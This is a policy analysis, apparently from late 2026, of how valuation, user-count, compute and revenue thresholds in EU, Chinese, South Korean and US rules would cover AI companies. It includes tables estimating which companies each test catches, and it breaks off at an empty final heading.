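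China's State Administration for Market Regulation proposed the strictest combination of tests in its *Guidelines for Internet Platform Categorization and Grading (Draft for Comment)* (2021). A "super platform" had to be worth at least 1 trillion yuan and have 500 million yearly users in China, two or more kinds of platform business, and great power to cut merchants off from consumers. A lower tier of "large platforms" began at 100 billion yuan and 50 million users. The consultation closed in November 2021, and the tracker Digital Policy Alert lists no later step.

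The three texts also treat private companies differently. The European law counts an "equivalent fair market value" for companies without a share price, and the Chinese draft accepts an appraisal. The American bill referred only to market capitalization, which only listed companies have, so its valuation test could not have covered OpenAI before a stock market listing.

### Expected power, and the difficulty of hiding it

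Valuation can show that investors expect a company to become powerful before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence's $32 billion valuation is an example.

The platform thresholds would still miss the lab, because $32 billion is less than half of €75 billion. A test meant to find such labs would need a threshold of roughly $10 billion. The twelve labs with nothing on sale that GeekWire counted in May 2026 had an average valuation of just under $11 billion. But a $10 billion threshold would also cover nearly every company in the S&P 500 index of large American companies, including railways and supermarkets, so the law would need a second test to show that a company develops AI. For example, it could combine the valuation threshold with California's compute threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The law would then cover Safe Superintelligence once the lab began a large enough training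 run, but not the railways.

Companies also have little reason to make themselves look less valuable. A low share price makes it more expensive to raise money, pay staff in shares or buy other firms. A company can reduce this year's revenue by delaying a sale until January, but to reduce its valuation it would have to persuade thousands of investors to pay less for its shares, which would harm its owners.

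A private company has more control over its valuation, because it negotiates the terms on which it sells shares. If the lab in the example had sold ordinary shares without the liquidation preference, investors would have paid $60 a share. Raising $1 billion would then have taken about 16.7 million shares, for a headline valuation of $6.4 billion. The existing owners would hold 84% of the lab instead of 90%, but their shares would be worth the same, because the new investors would have traded their protection for a larger stake. The lab could therefore have stayed under an $8 billion threshold at no real cost.

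A legislature could prevent this by requiring an independent valuation of each class of shares. American private companies already commission valuations of their ordinary shares for tax purposes when they grant employees stock options.

### Anthropic's first two weeks on the market

Anthropic sold its shares to investors at $83, and they opened at $111.50 on 19 November. On 24 November they closed at $81.91, as Faisal reported, and they fell as low as $73.85 that week. By 30 November they had recovered to $106.45, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). On 4 December they were 45% above the offer price, according to Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026). A Chinese market report, 新浪科技's *Anthropic上演大反转* (2026), attributes the swings partly to the small proportion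 of Anthropic's shares available to trade.

Based on the smaller share count, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at the close on 24 November and $1.4 trillion on 30 November. A $1.25 trillion threshold would have exempted it on the first date and covered it on the second, although its models, staff and customers had hardly changed in those six days. China's draft would be exposed to this problem because it uses the value on a single day.

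Averaging over a year removes most of the effect of a short swing in share price. If a share trades at $100 for 240 of the year's roughly 250 trading days and at $70 for the other ten, the 30% slump lowers the average by only 1.2%, to $98.80.

Averaging slows the law's response to lasting growth. Suppose a company's value doubles from €50 billion to €100 billion and stays there. If it doubles on 1 July, the average for the calendar year is about €75 billion, right at the European threshold. If it doubles on 1 August, the average is about €71 billion, and the company does not meet the threshold until the next financial year ends.

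These swings would not have mattered under any of the platform thresholds. Even at its lowest price, Anthropic was worth nearly $1 trillion, well above $550 billion. Volatility and the choice of share count matter mainly for companies close to a threshold.

Averaging helps less with private companies because they have few prices to average. Forlini reports that OpenAI is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering the valuation it wants. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) puts the reduced target at $1.25 trillion. If the round closed on those terms, the buyers of 1.6% of the company would set the price for all of it. Until then, a regulator would have to use the price from an earlier round or make its own estimate. Anthropic's average for 2026 would have a similar weakness because it would combine ten and a half months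 of private estimates with six weeks of market prices.

A yearly average also can't correct for a slump or boom that lasts longer than a year. Dina reports that Anthropic's fall in November was part of a wider sell-off of technology shares. On 4 December, Nvidia's shares fell 8% after its chief executive appeared before a Senate committee and a report described slow growth at OpenAI. An 8% fall from Nvidia's November value of about $3.6 trillion would be almost $290 billion, more than three times the European threshold. A valuation test could exempt labs during a long slump even if they were training more capable models than before, and could cover small companies during a long boom only because their share prices had risen.

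A merger can leave an AI company without a valuation of its own. SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026, in a deal that reportedly valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. SpaceX listed its shares in June and was worth about $1.95 trillion in November, ABC News reports. That valuation covers rockets, satellites and AI. If AI still made up a fifth of the total, it would be worth $390 billion, but the share price doesn't show whether investors still value AI at that share. SpaceX is large enough to pass any likely threshold. If the law counted the whole group's valuation, a small lab that joined such a group would also pass on the day of the merger.

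### Levies paid in shares, and other uses

Valuation fits best with a levy that companies pay in shares. If the government takes 1% of each company's shares, it needs the valuation only to decide which companies must pay, not to calculate how much. Safe Superintelligence would hand over shares worth about $320 million on paper and could keep the money it had raised for research. If the share price later fell, the public's holding would lose value too, whereas a cash levy would have been fixed at the boom-time price.

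Such a law would need to specify which shares the government receives. In the earlier example, 1% of the lab is one million shares. They are worth $100 million at the headline price, but if they are ordinary shares, they are actually worth $60 million.

Senator Sanders's bill would take equity from AI companies but would use receipts to determine which companies it covers, so it would exempt a lab with valuable shares and no sales. A valuation threshold would be a better fit for a levy on equity.

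Valuation is also useful in competition rules meant to apply before a company's position becomes hard to challenge. The Digital Markets Act, for example, covers companies that will foreseeably hold an entrenched position, as well as those that already do. Investors' hopes can be wrong, so there is good reason to combine valuation with evidence about users, as the Act does. Valuation is a poor proxy for dangerous capability, because share prices can rise without a matching increase in the danger a company's models pose. This happened on 30 November, when Anthropic's shares rose about 16%.

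California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, the federal FRONTIER Act and the EU AI Act do not use valuation to decide coverage. The Digital Markets Act is not an AI law, but its list of platform services includes search engines, cloud computing and virtual assistants. It defines a virtual assistant as software that handles questions or tasks and either provides access to other services or controls connected devices. A chatbot that books tables through restaurants' own websites could plausibly qualify.

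A company with such a chatbot could meet the valuation test years before the turnover test. Even at the end of 2025, Anthropic's worldwide revenue run rate was only about $9 billion, so it can't have had €7.5 billion in EU turnover that year. The first three years that could satisfy the turnover test are therefore 2026 to 2028. Anthropic could meet the valuation test after a single financial year, and whether the law covered it would then depend on how many Europeans used its service.

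## What do user counts show about an AI company's size?

A user count measures how many people a company's AI reaches. It doesn't show how heavily they use it, because someone who asks a chatbot one question a month counts the same as someone who talks to it for four hours a day.

A user count also depends on who does the counting and for what purpose. In October 2025, OpenAI told a developer conference that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. Two weeks later, it reported about 120.4 million monthly users to comply with an EU rule. Both figures can be right, because the first covered all use of ChatGPT worldwide and the second covered only people in the EU who used its search feature.

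### What counts as one user?

A company usually sees accounts and devices, not people. It would count someone with work and private accounts as two users and a family sharing a password as one. Many services, including ChatGPT, also work without an account. The company must then rely on traces such as cookies, and may count a person twice if they use both a phone and a laptop. Counting only registered users avoids this problem, but leaves out people who never sign up and can include people who signed up and never came back.

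Counting monthly instead of daily users can raise a service's total thirtyfold. A service with an average of a million daily users might have a million people who use it every day, or 30 million who each use it once a month. A daily count therefore favours services that people use often.

Four rules that apply to AI companies make these choices differently.

| Rule | Threshold | Whose use counts | What it leads to |
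|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million a month, averaged over six months | People in the EU who use an online platform or search engine | Designation as "very large", with risk assessments and independent audits |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act decree | 1 million a day, averaged over the last three months of the year | Users in South Korea of a foreign company's AI products | A duty to appoint a local representative |
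| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | 10,000 registered business users, and no set number for other registered users | Businesses established in the EU | A factor in deciding whether a model poses a systemic risk |
| California's AI Transparency Act | More than 1 million a month | "Visitors or users", with no location given | Labels and a detection tool for AI-made images, video and audio |

### ChatGPT and the 45 million threshold

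The Digital Services Act is the EU's main law on how online services handle illegal and harmful content. Its heaviest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Search engines must publish their average at least every six months, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. A person counts as a user if they enter a query and see results. Where possible, the company should avoid counting someone twice if they use both its app and its website.

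ChatGPT's search feature passed the threshold quickly. It averaged 41.3 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to March 2025, up from 11.2 million in the previous period, according to Search Engine Land. Euronews (2025) reported that the average reached 120.4 million in the next six months, and that OpenAI said this did not count all ChatGPT use. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives the latest figure, about 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026, which is more than four times the threshold.

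OpenAI counted searches because the DSA has no category for chatbots. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026), Vermeulen and Lemoine say they argued in 2023 that ChatGPT would meet this definition because it was about to gain web access. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) similarly argues that a service can be a search engine even if it writes an answer instead of listing links.

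On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, and Reddit and Roblox very large online platforms. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, all three services had declared at least 45 million users, and they have until January 2027 to comply. OpenAI must then assess and reduce risks, including those to elections, children and users' mental health. The deadline falls about 15 months after OpenAI first published a figure above the threshold.

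Euronews (2026) reported that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that can answer prompts partly by searching the web. The Commission could have treated it as a platform, but a chatbot writes its own answers instead of publishing material that users supply, as platforms do. Stan (2026) points out in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the platform label might also have helped OpenAI, because platform law generally protects companies from liability for what their users post. ChatGPT does resemble a platform in letting users publish customised versions of the chatbot for others, but OpenAI has not said how many people in the EU use these versions.

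It is still unclear whether the designation covers ordinary conversations. Stan, citing reporting by Politico, writes that a request to name the candidates in a local election should fall under the DSA, while a conversation about whom to vote for may not. Vermeulen and Lemoine see more room for the law to cover the chat function, because OpenAI must assess risks from its search engine and "related systems", and they think the chat function could qualify as one. They also note that the decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. The Commission similarly designated Snapchat because of its social network, not its private messages.

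The user count therefore triggers the duties but doesn't determine how much of the product they cover. Counting only search made a difference in the spring of 2025, when the published figure was 3.7 million below the threshold of 45 million but ChatGPT's total EU audience was almost certainly above it.

The search count also depends on how OpenAI designs the product. ChatGPT often determines automatically whether a question needs a web search. If OpenAI made it search more readily, more existing users would count as search users, even if no one new joined. This may explain part of the growth since 2024.

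A company that can't show which of its users count under a law may have to count all of them. The online retailer Zalando, which sells its own goods alongside those of other merchants, argued that only about 30 million of its users should count under the DSA, based on the other merchants' share of sales. The EU's General Court rejected this in September 2025. Zalando couldn't show which of its 83 million users had seen other merchants' listings, so the Commission was entitled to count them all. OpenAI can probably avoid this outcome, because it must be able to tell when its systems run a web search.

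Vermeulen and Lemoine add that ChatGPT's new status makes a gatekeeper designation under the Digital Markets Act more plausible, because that act also covers search engines, but ChatGPT would still have to meet the act's separate tests.

### South Korea's tests

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026. The act applies to foreign companies whose AI affects Korean users, and the decree requires the larger ones to appoint a representative in the country. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide from the US government, lists three size tests:

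- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won ($662 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least one million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the year.

A company of any size must also appoint a representative if the science ministry has fined it for disobeying an order to stop or correct a violation.

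A company qualifies if it meets any one test. The Korean lawyer 이 (2026) points out in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?* that a service with little revenue can still qualify through its users, and that exchange rates can change a company's status. For example, revenue of $680 million is about 1.03 trillion won at the US guide's rate of roughly 1,510 won to the dollar, but only 0.95 trillion won at 1,400.

No AI company is publicly known to have fallen under the decree because of its number of users alone. In September 2025, The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reported that both companies would have to comply. By August 2026, only Anthropic had finished appointing and registering a representative, according to *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐…정부, 해외 AI 기업과 연내 회동* (이, 2026) in ZDNet Korea. Google was amending its application, and OpenAI had not completed its own.

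The report doesn't include which test each company met, but all three would meet a test of total revenue if the decree counts worldwide sales. Even Anthropic, the smallest of the three, probably took in more than $1.6 billion in the last four months of 2025, based on its run rate that August.

The user test will rarely determine whether a company is covered, because the AI revenue threshold of 10 billion won is so low. A service with a million daily users reaches that threshold if it earns about $6.60 a year from each of them, or if it has 27,500 subscribers paying $20 a month. The user test matters mainly for free services with few advertisements and for new services. A chatbot launched in October could have a million daily users by the end of the year but only three months of sales.

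The total revenue test is much broader, but it covers only companies that the act treats as AI businesses. *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (이, 2026), a column by another Korean lawyer, explains that a shop becomes an AI business if it offers customers a chatbot built on someone else's model, but not if its staff only use AI for internal work. The conglomerate that only adapts AI for its own warehouses would therefore be exempt. But if it had no office in South Korea and offered a shopping chatbot to Korean customers, its sales of groceries and engines would put it over the threshold.

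That isn't much of a burden, because the representative mainly files safety reports, asks the ministry whether a system counts as high-impact, and helps keep the company's documents accurate. The fine for not appointing one is 20 million won, about $13,000, and the ministry is generally not imposing fines during 2026. ZDNet Korea reports that some in the industry think the large companies were slow to respond partly because they were already talking to the ministry about the act and saw no urgency in naming a formal contact. The ministry wants even companies with a Korean subsidiary to appoint a representative if the foreign head office runs the service.

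### Business users in the EU and visitors in California

When the Commission decides whether to designate a model below the EU AI Act's compute threshold, it must consider the factors in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, training data, test performance and number of users. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach if at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to it. It must also consider the number of registered end users, for which the act sets no threshold. Both user criteria date back to the political agreement of December 2023 (Fortune, 2023).

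Passing 10,000 business users settles only the question of a model's reach, so it doesn't automatically make the model a systemic risk. This is sensible, since a model that drafts invoices for 10,000 small firms may be harmless. A self-employed translator and a bank with 50,000 staff each count as one business, so the same number can cover very different situations. The annex also doesn't specify whether a business that registered but never used the model counts.

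California's AI Transparency Act, signed in 2024, is meant to help people recognise AI-made media. It applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system that has more than one million monthly visitors or users and is publicly accessible in California. These producers must provide a free tool for checking whether their system made an image, video or sound recording. They must also put a hidden label in such content and let users add a visible one. The legislature postponed the Act's start to 2 August 2026.

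The act doesn't require the million visitors to be in California. On a literal reading, it would cover an image generator with 1.2 million monthly visitors even if only 5,000 of them were Californians. It also doesn't specify whether to count each month separately or use an average, which matters for a company with 1.1 million visitors in December and 900,000 in January. "Visitors" could include people who open the website and leave without generating anything.

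A low threshold suits this law because labelling costs a company relatively little. But the act is meant to help people who see AI-made content, and they may never visit the system that made it. A video generator with 10,000 users could produce a fake that 50 million people watch on social media, and the company would still be far below the threshold.

### Who is missing from the count?

Many people use a model through another company's app. If an airline builds its customer service chatbot on a lab's model, the airline knows how many passengers use the chatbot, but the lab may see only one customer and a stream of requests. A law could require the airline to report its user numbers to the lab, but the lab would still have trouble working out its total number of users, because a passenger who also uses a bank's chatbot built on the same model would be counted twice.

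An assistant built into a larger product raises a different problem, because people may use it without choosing to. In July 2025, Google said that AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its search results, had more than 2 billion monthly users, while its Gemini app had 450 million. A count limited to the app would have missed most of the people who read the company's AI output.

The DSA can apply to some built-in assistants through the product that contains them, in which case the size of that product matters rather than how many people use the AI. The Commission had already designated Google Search as a very large search engine, and Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the research group AlgorithmWatch is using the law's data access rules to study whether AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. A Commission source told Agence Europe that the Commission's conclusion about ChatGPT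 would have been different if the chatbot had been part of a social network, as xAI's Grok is.

Phones can make users even harder to count. Since December 2024, Apple's assistant Siri has been able to pass questions to ChatGPT from people without an OpenAI account, and Apple hides their internet addresses. OpenAI therefore cannot easily tell whether several questions came from the same person.

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, can distort a user count in either direction. An office worker might run twenty agents through one account and count as one user, even if the agents use as much computing as hundreds of ordinary customers. But if the agents visit other companies' chatbots without logging in, each may look like a new visitor. The DSA lets companies exclude automated visits that they can identify without extra tracking of individuals. Identifying these visits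 was easier when bots behaved very differently from people. California's act has no rule on automated visits.

Developers of open models can count downloads but usually not users. Meta said in March 2025 that its Llama models had reached a billion downloads. One downloaded copy might support an app with a million users or sit unused on a laptop, and one company may download the same model hundreds of times while testing its software. An open model could reach more people than most chatbots even if its developer had almost no users of its own.

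A user threshold misses a model that a developer uses only internally, even if it is the company's most capable, because the model has no public users. This gap is serious for rules about dangerous capabilities or model theft, but not for rules about advertising to children, since children cannot use an internal model.

### Chatbots for consumers and models for businesses

Suppose a lab has no consumer app and sells access to its model to 20,000 companies. One customer is a bank whose 50,000 staff use the model at work and whose 10 million account holders ask it questions in the bank's app. Depending on how the law counts users, the bank could add one user, 50,000 or about 10 million to the lab's total.

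The DSA's threshold wouldn't cover the lab, since the lab runs neither a search engine nor a platform. South Korea's user test might not cover it either, although the lab's AI revenue would almost certainly exceed the 10 billion won threshold. The business criterion in Annex XIII fits the lab much better, because the Commission would presume that its model had a high impact on the market if more than half of its 20,000 customers were established in the EU.

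The difference matters for comparing Anthropic and OpenAI. Their revenues are close when both count sales through partners in full, but Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and OpenAI has a far larger consumer audience. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had more than 300,000 business customers worldwide. If at least one in thirty of them was in the EU, it had reached 10,000 there.

A ranking by consumer users would therefore put OpenAI well ahead, which suits a rule about election misinformation or children's mental health but would be misleading for a rule about how much the economy depends on a company. If a chatbot fails for a day, millions of people have to look things up elsewhere, but the failure of a model that thousands of businesses rely on may also stop payments, customer service and software updates for people who have never heard of its developer.

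## Which companies does each test catch today?

At the end of 2026, SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI and Alphabet pass, or probably pass, all seven tests below. Anthropic probably fails one, and Safe Superintelligence fails four.

- more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of training compute, as in the EU AI Act
- more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which makes a company a frontier developer in California
- more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and $500 million in gross revenue, the test for a large frontier developer in California, New York and Illinois
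- the two upper tiers of the FRONTIER Act
- Anthropic's June 2026 test, which is 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion a year in AI research spending
- $200 million in AI receipts, from Senator Sanders's bill
- 45 million monthly users in the EU, from the Digital Services Act

### The figures

Training compute has the weakest data. Epoch AI lists 33 models that it estimates took at least 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, but the list stops around the middle of 2025. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI may estimate a model's compute from its scores on standard tests. It tried this method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It labels its least certain figures "speculative", which in its main database means the true number could be 30 times higher or lower.

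The Beijing lab Moonshot reported that Kimi K2, a 2025 model, has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Its training compute is therefore 6 × (3.2 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (1.55 × 10<sup>13</sup>), or about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Moonshot and DeepSeek have both released newer models than those in the table.

Revenue is easier to estimate. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic took in $17 billion that quarter and still made an operating loss. Most other specialist labs earn far less. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put every other dedicated model developer, including the Chinese labs and the French company Mistral, below $1 billion a year. AIMultiple lists Mistral at about $400 million, but the same list has OpenAI at $13 billion, its level in August 2025, so the Mistral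 figure is probably more than a year old. The large listed companies' figures come from their annual reports. Some are also old, but these companies would pass every revenue test here even if their sales had halved.

Hardly any company publishes what it spends on developing AI. Epoch AI could break down spending for only three AI companies, and it couldn't separate staff costs for one, Anthropic. The table therefore gives the nearest available figure, such as a company's total research budget. The big cloud companies' capital spending on AI is no substitute, because it includes data centre leases and power contracts, and many of the chips serve customers. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put that spending at nearly $700 billion for 2026.

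User counts are incomplete because companies choose what to publish. According to Everything-PR, Anthropic doesn't publish consumer numbers, xAI publishes few figures regularly, and Meta reports Meta AI together with its other platforms. Most of the worldwide figures below come from VoxBooster's *AI Chatbot Statistics 2026*, a secondary source that combines figures from different dates.

The last two rows cover Safe Superintelligence, a highly valued lab that had no sales in July, and Perplexity, an AI search company that relies largely on other companies' models. The Decoder reports that Perplexity has passed $500 million in annualised revenue.

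| Company | Largest known training run (FLOP) | Annual revenue | AI revenue | Development spending | Valuation | Monthly users of its AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> (Claude Opus 4, speculative) | $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone | All of it | Unknown; all computing cost nearly $10 billion in that quarter | About $1.6 trillion (4 December 2026) | 12.5 million (weak estimate) |
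| OpenAI | 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> (GPT-4.5, estimate) | Almost $50 billion (run rate, September 2026) | All of it | About $14 billion on research computing in 2024 and 2025 (partly projected) | $852 billion (November 2026) | 1 billion (estimate) |
| Alphabet | 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> (Gemini 1.0 Ultra, estimate) | Over $400 billion (2025) | Unknown | $49 billion on all research (2024) | Over $1 trillion (end of 2025) | 750 to 900 million (Gemini app, estimates) |
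| Microsoft | Unknown | $282 billion (year to June 2025) | $13 billion (run rate, January 2025) | $32 billion on all research (year to June 2025) | Over $1 trillion (end of 2025) | Unknown |
| Meta | 5.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> (Llama 4 Behemoth, preliminary) | $201 billion (2025) | Unknown | $44 billion on all research (2024) | Over $1 trillion (end of 2025) | Unknown |
| Amazon | Unknown | $717 billion (2025) | Unknown | Unknown | Over $1 trillion (end of 2025) | Unknown |
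| SpaceX with xAI | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> (Grok 4, estimate) | $18.7 billion (2025) | About $500 million at xAI (2025 estimate), plus $15 billion a year in rent from Anthropic | Unknown; xAI's operating loss was $6.4 billion in 2025 | $1.95 trillion (November 2026) | 64 million (Grok, estimate) |
| Nvidia | 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> (Nemotron-4 340B) | $216 billion (year to January 2026) | Most of it, from chips and systems | $13 billion on all research (year to January 2025) | $5.1 trillion (September 2026), about $3.6 trillion (November) | Unknown |
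| Mistral | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> (Mistral Large 2, estimate) | About $400 million (2025 estimate) | All of it | Unknown | $20 billion (June 2026, weak source) | Unknown |
| DeepSeek | 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> (R1, calculated) | Under $1 billion (estimate) | Nearly all | Unknown; servers worth about $1.6 billion (January 2025 estimate) | Over $50 billion (June 2026) | 97 million (April 2025) |
| Moonshot | 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> (Kimi K2, calculated) | Under $1 billion (estimate) | All of it | Unknown | About $20 billion (mid-2026, estimate) | Unknown |
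| Alibaba | 7.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> (Qwen2.5-72B) | $137 billion (year to March 2025) | Unknown | $8 billion on all research (year to March 2025) | About $350 billion (end of 2025) | Unknown |
| Safe Superintelligence | Unknown | None (July 2026) | None | Unknown; has raised $7 billion | $32 billion (July 2026) | None |
| Perplexity | None known on this scale | Over $500 million (run rate) | All of it | Unknown | About $20 billion (September 2025) | 45 million (estimate) |

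OpenAI's valuation is from Bessemer Venture Partners and Newcomer's *The AI 100* (2026), DeepSeek's is from Cravath's *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026), and Nvidia's September figure is from Dominican Republic Post's *What are the biggest AI companies and how much are they worth?* (2026). Mistral's is from a vendor's page, *Top AI Companies to Watch in 2026*, which also gives the higher figure for Gemini. None of the seven tests uses valuation, so errors in that column don't affect the results.

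### Who is in and who is out

In the next table, a question mark means that there isn't enough public data to tell whether a company meets the test. The results cover only size, not whether the law in question applies to a foreign company. As in the Digital Services Act, the user test counts any large platform or search engine that the group owns, whether or not it is an AI product.

| Company | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>26</sup> and $500 million revenue | FRONTIER Act's upper tiers | Anthropic's test | $200 million AI receipts | 45 million EU users |
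|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In | Probably in | Probably in | Probably very large | In | In | Probably out |
| OpenAI | In | Probably in | Probably in | Probably very large | In | In | In |
| Alphabet | In | Probably in | Probably in | Probably very large | In | In | In |
| Microsoft | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | In | In |
| Meta | In | Probably in | Probably in | Probably very large | In | ? | In |
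| Amazon | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | In | In |
| SpaceX with xAI | In | In | In | Large, probably very large | In | In | In |
| Nvidia | In | ? | ? | ? | Probably in | In | Probably out |
| Mistral | Probably in | ? | Probably out | ? | ? | Probably in | Probably out |
| DeepSeek | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | Probably out |
| Moonshot | ? | ? | Probably out | ? | ? | ? | Probably out |
| Alibaba | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | Probably in | In |
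| Safe Superintelligence | ? | ? | Out | Neither | ? | Out | Out |
| Perplexity | Probably out | Probably out | Probably out | Probably neither | Probably out | Probably in | Probably out |

The threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is the hardest for outsiders to apply. Five companies meet it or probably do, and outsiders can't tell whether eight others do. Epoch AI's list gives figures above 10<sup>26</sup> for only two companies, xAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's figure is uncertain, because Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4 took between 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, which could put it on either side of the threshold. Epoch AI's largest figure for OpenAI is below the threshold.

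OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet probably meet the compute test, judging by newer models and computing budgets. A forum post, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, guesses that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025, were sized for 10 to 25 times the compute of the original GPT-4. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that is between 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> and 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The post is speculative, but OpenAI and Anthropic also have budgets large enough to afford a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which costs about $139 million at the rental price assumed earlier. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expected to spend about $9 billion on computing for research and development in 2025, enough for about 65 such runs. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing of all kinds in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*,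 and one run would have cost 1.4% of that amount.

Meta is in a similar position. Epoch AI counts Meta's lab among the five best-resourced frontier developers, with OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google's lab. Given how much Meta has spent since 2025, it has probably done a training run twice the size of Llama 4 Behemoth.

Microsoft and Amazon also have the money and the chips, but having chips doesn't show that a company has trained a large model. Anthropic also uses Amazon's chips, for example, and the two companies share the largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of, in New Carlisle, Indiana. Microsoft's large stake in OpenAI doesn't make it a frontier developer under California's law, because OpenAI did the training. Epoch AI searched Microsoft's releases exhaustively and listed nothing above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which suggests that Microsoft was still below the EU threshold in mid-2025.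 It searched Amazon's releases only briefly.

More than five companies may well be above 10<sup>26</sup> by now. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above it by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from about 10 to 80.

The top tier of the FRONTIER Act, which requires $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in development spending over 36 months, would probably cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX. OpenAI's research computing costs for 2024 and 2025 total about $14 billion, excluding salaries. In December 2025, Anthropic projected a loss for the year of $5.2 billion before interest, tax and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion, which implies costs of about $9.7 billion. Its operating costs in the third quarter of 2026 exceeded its revenue of $17 billion. Together, these costs come to more than $26 billion,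 so Anthropic would pass the spending test if about 40% of that went into development, even without counting the other quarters.

### The companies whose status changes

**Nvidia**, best known as a chip supplier, also trains models and gives them away. Nemotron-4 340B took 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which puts Nvidia over the EU threshold. Nvidia would probably also meet Anthropic's test, since a company with a $13 billion research budget almost certainly spends at least $1 billion of it on AI. On these figures, Meta, which The Next Web listed only as a possible fifth company, clearly qualifies, and Nvidia is probably a sixth. At a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, however, outsiders can't tell whether Nvidia qualifies, because it hasn't described some of its training runs well enough for them to estimate the compute.

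**Mistral** is probably covered in the EU and exempt from California's heavier duties. The estimated training compute for Mistral Large 2 is about twice the EU threshold. California's heavier duties apply only if a company has trained a model with about five times as much compute as Mistral Large 2 and had more than $500 million in revenue in 2025. Mistral's revenue was probably below that. Growth in 2026 could end the exemption in January 2027.

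**Safe Superintelligence** fails every test that requires sales or users. Anthropic's test is the only combined one that could cover it, because that test allows research spending in place of revenue. The same would apply to Prometheus, Jeff Bezos's company, which is building software to design and manufacture complex systems. Cravath reports that Prometheus raised $12 billion at a valuation of $41 billion. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company could spend nearly all of that money on a very large model and stay in the bottom tier until its revenue passed $50 million.

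Only the receipts test catches Perplexity, and only if it counts services built on other companies' models. A company that meets the test must hand over half its shares, according to the summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. The same test could miss Meta, even though Meta trains very large models. Meta earns its money from advertisements, so its AI receipts could stay below $200 million unless advertising that relies on AI counts.

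**Anthropic** passes or probably passes every test except the user test. The estimate of 12.5 million monthly users is weak and may be far out of date, but Claude would need more than three times as many users, all of them in the EU, to reach 45 million. The user test also excludes some better-known consumer products. Perplexity has about 45 million users worldwide. Grok would need 70% of its users to be in the EU, and DeepSeek almost half. Google's Gemini app would need only about 6%, so it may well be over the threshold, though Google would be covered without the app.

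**SpaceX** passes every test, partly for reasons unrelated to its own models. Most of its non-AI revenue comes from rockets and satellite internet. The social network X, which came with xAI, has more than 45 million users in the EU, but Grok almost certainly doesn't. Most of SpaceX's AI revenue comes from a competitor, Anthropic. Your AI Reference (2026), citing CNBC, reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for computing at a data centre in Memphis. That is about $200 million every five days. Either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice, which could cut SpaceX's AI revenue by many billions of dollars without any change to Grok.

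The merger between SpaceX and xAI in February 2026 may not have changed xAI's status. ABC News' *AI companies are barreling toward huge Wall Street debuts* (2026) notes that Elon Musk was a controlling shareholder in both companies. California's affiliate rule would therefore have added SpaceX's revenue to xAI's even before they merged.

The user test can also catch companies for products that have little to do with AI. Of the seven companies that pass it, only OpenAI does so because of a chatbot. Microsoft passes through Bing and LinkedIn, Meta through Facebook and Instagram, Amazon through its shop, and Alibaba through the shopping site AliExpress. Google's search engine is a mixed case, since many of its results now begin with an AI-written answer.

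### Cursor before SpaceX bought it

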